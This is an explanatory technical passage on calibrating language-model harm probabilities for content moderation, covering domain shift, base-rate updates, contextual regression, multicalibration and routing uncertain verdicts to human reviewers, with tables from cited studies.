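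Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting from unlabelled texts unless something is known about how the setting's labels relate to its texts. To apply their argument to harm, suppose two platforms receive identical-looking texts with identical scores, but 25% are harmful under one platform's policy and 75% under the other's. A method that uses only the texts must give both platforms the same probability of harm, which will be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

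### Using a correction on new content

Platforms often have labels for one kind of content but need scores for another. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted to one domain still works in another. Eight small chat models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension and code. None of the domains concerned harmful content.

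For each model, the researchers fitted corrections on 24 labelled items from one domain and tested them on 24 items from another, which gave 448 combinations. They also tried corrections fitted on several domains at once and on 16 labelled items from the new domain. The change in Brier score is relative to the uncorrected scores, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
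|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | The new domain, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | The new domain, 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Fitting the correction on 16 labels from the new domain worked at least as well as fitting it on 168 labels from the other seven, though the margins of error overlap. The change of domain hurt Platt scaling more, probably because its intercept reflects how often answers were correct in the old domains, and that rate may be quite different in the new one. In a fifth of the fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the corrected scores hardly depended on the model's answers.

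The improvements look large partly because the original scores were so poor. The best method reduced the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give. The corrections mostly removed unjustified certainty, and the models were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones both before and after.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain did more harm to models that started with better scores. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average Brier score started at 0.299, and this scaling made 55% of the combinations worse. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved them without making any combination worse. The Claude results cover only one model and 56 combinations.

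Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a user could tell from a change in the share of correct answers that a correction would fail. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, and the data were compatible with no correlation. When they repeated the study with answers from a different model, the correlation fell to 0.09.

The same gap can accompany opposite results. Suppose a model gives half of all posts a harm probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and is perfectly calibrated on one platform, so half of the posts there are harmful. A second platform has the same distribution of scores and the same share of harmful posts, but 75% of the posts scored 0.25 are harmful and 25% of those scored 0.75 are. Every score on the second platform is therefore off by 0.5.

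Correcting scores can also make a threshold chosen for the old scores unsuitable. In one test, users accepted a verdict if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise left the item undecided. Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37%. Each undecided item carried a penalty of 0.5, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A platform should therefore choose its thresholds again after any correction.

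Some evidence suggests that harm judgements also need labels from the new content. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures for three guard models on 100 items from WildGuardMix and compared them with the temperatures from XSTest. The table gives the ECE on the WildGuardMix test set.

| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, prompts | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
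| Llama-Guard2, prompts | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama-Guard3, prompts | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| Llama-Guard, responses | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama-Guard2, responses | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama-Guard3, responses | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

The temperature fitted on XSTest barely helped on prompts, and it made two guards' calibration worse on responses. The temperature fitted on WildGuardMix was better in all six cases, but the ECE on prompts stayed above 0.16, probably because these guards miss many harmful prompts and a single temperature cannot correct a bias towards "safe".

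### Training a model to be calibrated

A platform that fine-tunes its own moderation model can influence calibration during training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared two common ways to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets, OpenAI's moderation dataset and XSTest, concern harm. They took 500 training examples from the OpenAI dataset and used XSTest only for testing. The other two datasets contain multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science.

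In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the correct label immediately, without reasoning first. The training minimises log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. In reinforcement learning, the model reasons before it answers and gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with probability 0.6 therefore gets the same reward as one given with probability 0.99. The table gives the results for the two harm datasets, with confidence measured as the probability of the label token.

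| Model and training | Accuracy, OpenAI | ECE, OpenAI | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained on the task | 82.2% | 0.162 | 74.9% | 0.230 |
| 1.7B, supervised | 83.7% | 0.035 | 76.0% | 0.119 |
| 1.7B, reinforcement | 87.8% | 0.122 | 79.8% | 0.202 |
| 4B, untrained on the task | 74.1% | 0.243 | 80.9% | 0.182 |
| 4B, supervised | 87.5% | 0.053 | 86.2% | 0.083 |
| 4B, reinforcement | 89.0% | 0.110 | 87.8% | 0.122 |
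| 8B, untrained on the task | 81.8% | 0.173 | 83.6% | 0.155 |
| 8B, supervised | 88.1% | 0.039 | 86.8% | 0.068 |
| 8B, reinforcement | 88.8% | 0.107 | 86.2% | 0.135 |

Supervised training gave by far the lowest ECE, even on XSTest, which the models had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning usually gave the highest accuracy, but its ECE almost exactly matched its error rate in every row. The 1.7B model, for example, misjudged 12.2% of the OpenAI texts and had an ECE of 0.122. The two match when a model gives nearly every verdict a confidence close to 1, so reinforcement learning lowered ECE only because the models made fewer mistakes.

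Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the model's reasoning, which settles the verdict before the model writes the label, so the label token only repeats it. They argue that reinforcement learning cannot fix this by rewarding better-calibrated answers, because the original model does not produce any to reward.

Their method therefore adjusts the probability of the label token directly during reinforcement learning. They report that it preserves the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and lowers ECE by up to 9 percentage points. On the common-sense questions, a 9-point reduction would still leave the 1.7B model with an ECE of about 0.15, twice the 0.074 it had after supervised training. A platform that mainly needs calibrated scores may thus do better with supervised training, although accuracy would be a few points lower.

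## Combining the model's probability with contextual information

A harm probability describes one text, but a platform usually also has information about where the text appeared, who wrote it, what came before it and how common harmful posts are. Contextual calibration, despite its name, uses none of this information. The simplest information to use is the base rate of harmful posts.

### Updating for the base rate

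Let π be the share of harmful items in the stream. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged item is harmful and the chance that it is harmless:

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × π / P(flag)

P(harmless | flag) = P(flag | harmless) × (1 − π) / P(flag)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(flag) and leaves:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If 2% of texts are harmful, the prior odds of harm are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. On Hu's benchmark, a flag from Gemma-2-9B had a likelihood ratio of 3.4, and one from gpt-4.1-mini had 13.2. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives odds of 0.069 and 0.269, which are probabilities of about 6.5% and 21%. When half the texts were harmful, the probabilities were 77% and 93%.

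The same arithmetic works for a probability. If a model is calibrated on a set where half the texts are harmful, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.67 in a setting where only 2% are, and a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.16.

This update assumes that harmful items look the same in both settings, as do harmless ones, so the scores within each class have the same distribution. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, contrast this assumption with a stable calibration curve, under which a given score means the same chance of harm everywhere. They apply both ideas to estimating how many comments on news topics are toxic. When harmful posts become rarer, the first assumption requires lowering a score of 0.9, whereas the second leaves it unchanged.

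Whether to update the model's probability for a different base rate depends on why the base rates differ. If a forum's volunteers delete nine in ten harmful posts at random before the model sees them, the remaining harmful posts resemble the deleted ones, and the update is right. A gardening forum may instead have few harmful posts because few of its posts resemble threats. The model already gives those posts low scores, so the update would count the difference twice.

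A platform can partly check the assumption without labels by measuring how many posts Gemma flags. If Gemma had the same error rates on a stream with 2% harmful posts as on the benchmark, it would flag 28.5% of all posts. If it flags only 5%, the harmless posts must be easier to classify than Hu's, some of which come from a set written to sound dangerous. Provided that Gemma still catches 92.5% of the harmful posts, 37% of its flags are correct, compared with 6.5% at the benchmark's error rates.

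### Adding other facts

A logistic regression can combine the model's probability with any number of facts about the setting:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

Here p is the model's probability, each x is 1 if a fact holds and 0 otherwise, and the platform fits a, b and the weights c on its own labelled items. Without the x terms, the formula is Platt scaling. If b is fixed at 1 and the only other term is the change in log prior odds, it is the base-rate update.

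Suppose a chat model sees only the football fan's post, "we are going to destroy you on Saturday", and gives it a harm probability of 0.30. The weights in this example are invented.

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.00 |
| Model's probability (log-odds −0.85, weight 0.8) | −0.68 |
| Source: a football forum | −1.50 |
| Category: threats | +0.40 |
| Policy: the strict version | +0.50 |
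| Total | −2.28 |

The total corresponds to a harm probability of 0.09. If the same user posted a rival fan's home address an hour earlier, and that fact has a weight of 2.00, the total rises to −0.28 and the probability to 0.43.

Now suppose the platform also puts the earlier message in the prompt, and the chat model raises its answer from 0.30 to 0.60. If the platform keeps the old weights, the regression adds another 2.00 for a message the model has already taken into account, and the result is 0.67. To avoid this double counting, the platform should refit the regression on scores from the new prompt. The weight for the earlier message will then shrink to reflect only the information the model did not use. The platform should also refit the regression if the prompt tells the model how rare harmful posts are.

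Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each fact can also count the same evidence twice. If aggressive users gather in certain forums, a user's history and choice of forum overlap as evidence. A regression allows for the overlap because it fits all the weights together.

The regression needs labels from every source that gets a weight, and Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that an intercept taken from elsewhere can make the probabilities worse. Giving a weight to a forum where harmful posts are common also raises the harm probability of every post there, including those by polite members. Some platforms may find that unfair even if it makes the probabilities more accurate.

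### What earlier messages add

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) studied some 8,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled twice, first alone and then with up to five preceding tweets. The majority label changed for 12% of them, and 81% of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic, often because the earlier tweets showed that swear words were friendly emphasis. One of the researchers then read all 1,070 changed cases. Context was needed in 55% of them, so it made a real difference to about 7% of all the tweets. In 31% of the changed cases one of the two labels was a mistake, and in the remaining 14% the tweet was unclear either way.

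They also trained BERT-based classifiers with and without the earlier messages. The table gives F1 for the toxic class. The last column shows the best of three designs that process each message separately.

| Test set | Post alone | Post and context joined | Best separate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Tweets whose label had changed | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| Reddit, hate speech | 0.803 | 0.669 | 0.811 |
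| Reddit, abuse | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Reddit, abuse that annotators could identify only in context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

Joining the context to the post usually made the classifier worse, which Anuchitanukul and colleagues attribute to BERT's input limit cutting off long conversations. Current models accept much longer inputs. The separate designs gained little except in the last row, where every post is abusive. There the F1 scores imply that the classifier caught 52% of the posts instead of 39%, but false alarms cannot be measured on a set with no harmless posts.

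Other results are just as mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists three earlier studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. It also cites work in which generic extra context had a negligible or negative effect.

Recent studies put the context in a chat model's prompt. *ModelCitizens* (2025) uses a prompt with separate fields for the context, the statement and a reply, and instructs the model to judge the statement alone if there is no context. *Words Like Knives* (2025) asks GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how problematic a turn in a conversation is. It gives them the turn alone, then adds the whole conversation, and then adds the history of the relationship. The study compares the three conditions using F1, which evaluates the ratings and not the calibration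 of any probability. To measure calibration, researchers would need a harm probability for the same item under each condition and could then compare Brier scores.

More context can also distract a model from the item it should judge, as Liu and colleagues' test with blank responses showed.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a model assigns each of 100 English posts and 100 Swahili posts a 0.7 probability of being harmful, and 90 of the English posts and 50 of the Swahili posts are harmful. Overall, 140 of the 200 posts are harmful, or 70%, so neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling fitted to all the posts would change the score, even though it is 0.2 too low for English and 0.2 too high for Swahili. Even a regression that includes the source uses the same slope for the model's score across all sources.

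*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for English, such as Llama 3, stay calibrated only in English, though it did not test harm judgements.

*Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared the uncertainty of 11 models on two hate-speech datasets that record each annotator's gender and ethnicity. Eight were fine-tuned classifiers, and the others were versions of Mistral, OLMo and Bloom. Some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence.

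A pooled correction can make that kind of mismatch worse. For example, a model might judge 80% of the texts correctly in each of two groups, with a confidence of 0.95 in the first and 0.75 in the second. If nearly all the labelled texts come from the first group, the fitted temperature will be about 2.1. This lowers 0.95 to 0.80, which matches the model's accuracy, but it also lowers 0.75 to 0.63. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on the second group and is now underconfident by 0.17, even though the pooled ECE has improved.

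Urbinati and colleagues' basic measure is the model's Brier score against one annotator's label minus its Brier score against the majority label. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.7, its score is 0.09 against "hateful" and 0.49 against "not hateful". The difference is therefore 0.40 for an annotator who chose "not hateful" when the majority chose "hateful". For an annotator who agrees with the majority, the difference is always 0, however wrong the model is. The measure therefore mixes the model's uncertainty with how often a group dissents, and does not measure calibration directly.

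### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires the scores to be right within every group on a list: among the items in a group that get 0.7, 70% must be harmful. The groups may overlap, so one post can count as "in Swahili", "about religion" and "a reply". Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models' answers to factual questions. The basic algorithm works as follows:

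1. Find the combination of group and score level with the largest squared gap between the average score and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of items.
2. Shift the scores of those items by the gap.
3. Repeat until every weighted gap is small.

Each round lowers the Brier score on the labelled data, apart from small rounding effects. But a combination such as "Swahili replies about religion scored 0.7" may contain only a few items, in which case the algorithm fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct larger sets, such as all the items in a group with scores up to 0.7. They fit a slope and an intercept for each set and stop when the Brier score on held-out items no longer falls.

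A logistic regression on the score and the group indicators, like the one above, gives a weaker guarantee. It makes the average score in each group match that group's share of positive items, but scores of 0.9 that are too high can still offset scores of 0.1 that are too low.

Most examples have no group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues formed groups either by clustering the prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) or by asking the language model yes/no questions, such as whether a prompt was ambiguous. A moderation platform could ask whether a post quotes someone else. The platform must be able to tell which groups a new post belongs to. This rules out grouping by annotators' ethnicity, because a new post has no annotators yet.

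The table gives their results for 16 subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaged over four language models. The error is the squared gap between score and frequency within a subject, and each subject has equal weight in the average.

| Correction | Average squared error within subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.091 |
| One slope and intercept for all questions | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression with groups | 0.027 |
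| Basic multicalibration algorithm | 0.041 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | 0.023 |

The pooled correction achieved most of the improvement, and the basic algorithm did worse because it overfit. Multicalibration is worth the trouble mainly where the errors run in different directions for different groups. Its guarantee does not cover adversarial prompts, which matters for moderation because some users try to evade the filter.

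In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a language model judges which of two answers a person would prefer. A multicalibration algorithm then corrects the model's confidence using the original score and an embedding of the text, without needing a list of groups. The paper proves that a group has no bias from missing information if the embedding fully captures either what explains the judge's errors or what identifies the group.

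When both are missing, calibration within a group can be very poor. In the proof's example, a judge always answers 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated overall, although every item in one group has the same true label. Supplying the group indicator directly solves this, so a platform that suspects a problem with a dialect should include the dialect as a feature. On five preference benchmarks, the method made the judge more accurate and reduced errors both for groups the researchers had named and for groups they had not. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adds signals from the model's written reasoning to the same general approach.

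The tests closest to harm judgements use smaller classifiers. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) used toxicity scores from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on CivilComments, a set of 447,998 online comments labelled for toxicity. The eight groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, women, Muslims or Black people. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) used the same comments with BERT. A comparable test of a chat model's harm probabilities would need little more than those comments and a prompt.

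### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

The second model in Bachar and colleagues' moderation system, which they call a meta-model, estimates the chance that a verdict is right. The moderating model answers with a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy does not settle the case. The meta-model uses three kinds of features:

- **Token probabilities:** the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread over more answers. They compute these for the five likeliest tokens and again for the four permitted digits.
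- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 100 and a band from "very low" to "very high".
- **Inconclusive answers:** one indicator for missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, and one for a gap in the policy.

All of these are the model's own outputs. Only the indicators for inconclusive answers refer to the setting, and they show only that something is missing. Bachar and colleagues propose using these indicators to send cases with poor evidence to senior reviewers and to revise the policy where it has gaps. They also computed features from written reasoning but left them out because reasoning inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration.

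The meta-model is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It is trained to predict 1 when a verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, and a further step turns its output into a probability, s. If s reaches a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, a person reviews it. When an answer was inconclusive, the researchers reran the prompt and forced a yes or no so that every case had a verdict to score.

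The study tested nine models on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven of them also on OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 English texts. Removing some of the correct verdicts raised the share of errors to about 15% of each test set. On a platform where errors are rarer, s would need the same base-rate update as a harm probability.

The table shows the results for the texts. The AUROC measures how well a score separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and "single" is the best of three simple token-probability scores. The last two columns show recalculated costs, for a reason explained below. Trusting every verdict costs $127.

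| Model | AUROC, single | AUROC, meta-model | Published cost, single | Published cost, meta-model | Recalculated, single | Recalculated, meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | $132 | $38 | $229 | $127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | $74 | $51 | $183 | $134 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | $69 | $45 | $176 | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | $122 | $77 | $219 | $170 |
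| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | $74 | $41 | $175 | $133 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | $97 | $69 | $201 | $170 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | $98 | $56 | $138 | $153 |

The meta-model ranked verdicts better for all seven models, though the gain was tiny for GPT-4o. On the videos, its AUROC was clearly higher for only three of the nine models, and it fell from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

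The published costs come from this formula, where m is the cost of a mistake that nobody catches and r is the cost of a review:

cost = m × (wrong verdicts trusted) + r × (right verdicts reviewed) + (r − m) × (wrong verdicts reviewed)

Bachar and colleagues estimated m, the cost of a missed mistake, from the customers a business would lose, and r, the cost of a review, from reviewers' pay. They set r at about 0.64m. The last term of the formula credits m for every mistake a reviewer catches, but the first term already excludes those mistakes, so the formula counts the saving twice. Counting it once would mean charging only m for each missed mistake and r for each review.

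Under that count, which assumes that reviewers are always right, using the meta-model costs the same as trusting every verdict for GPT-4o-mini ($127) and more for the other six models. When a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the published figures imply that about 95 of the 148 reviewed verdicts were wrong, which is 64%.

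The meta-model still beats the single scores for six of the seven models, and it would save money if reviews were cheaper. At r = 0.2 m, the same 148 reviews would bring GPT-4o-mini's total cost to about $65. In general, a verdict should go to a person if its chance of being wrong exceeds r / m. When r / m is 0.64, this means reviewing verdicts with s below 0.36, but the published formula implies reviewing all verdicts with s below 0.68.

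A table of other cost ratios in Bachar and colleagues' extended version does not resolve the question. It lists GPT-4o-mini costs of 78, 38 and 178 at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9, but cost under their formula rises steadily with the ratio, so the cost at 0.64 should be between 78 and 178.

They also removed one kind of feature at a time. For most models, removing the token probabilities raised the cost on the texts the most. Removing stated confidence raised it by roughly 5–15%, so stated confidence added information that the token probabilities lacked. The indicators for inconclusive answers helped the two Flash-Lite models most, although fewer than 5% of the answers were inconclusive. These comparisons use the published cost formula, so the order of the features is more reliable than the percentages.

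### Looking up context only when the model is unsure

Collecting context for every post takes considerable resources. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that searches for context only when a judge model is uncertain whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The model first judges the answer without searching. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web and the model judges again using the results. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it gives no verdict and leaves the case to a person. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a permitted error rate of 20%, about 45% of the cases in one set of trivia questions needed no search.

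Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds on labelled cases so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high probability. To allow for chance, they compare the limit with an upper bound on the error rate. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, for example, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 10%, so the thresholds would not meet a limit of 8%. The bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs for the best one weakens it, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

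A moderation system could look up earlier messages, the author's history or local slang in the same way. This would help when the model is uncertain about a post, but not when it misclassifies one with high confidence, such as the coded threat about a barbecue, because only uncertainty would trigger a lookup.
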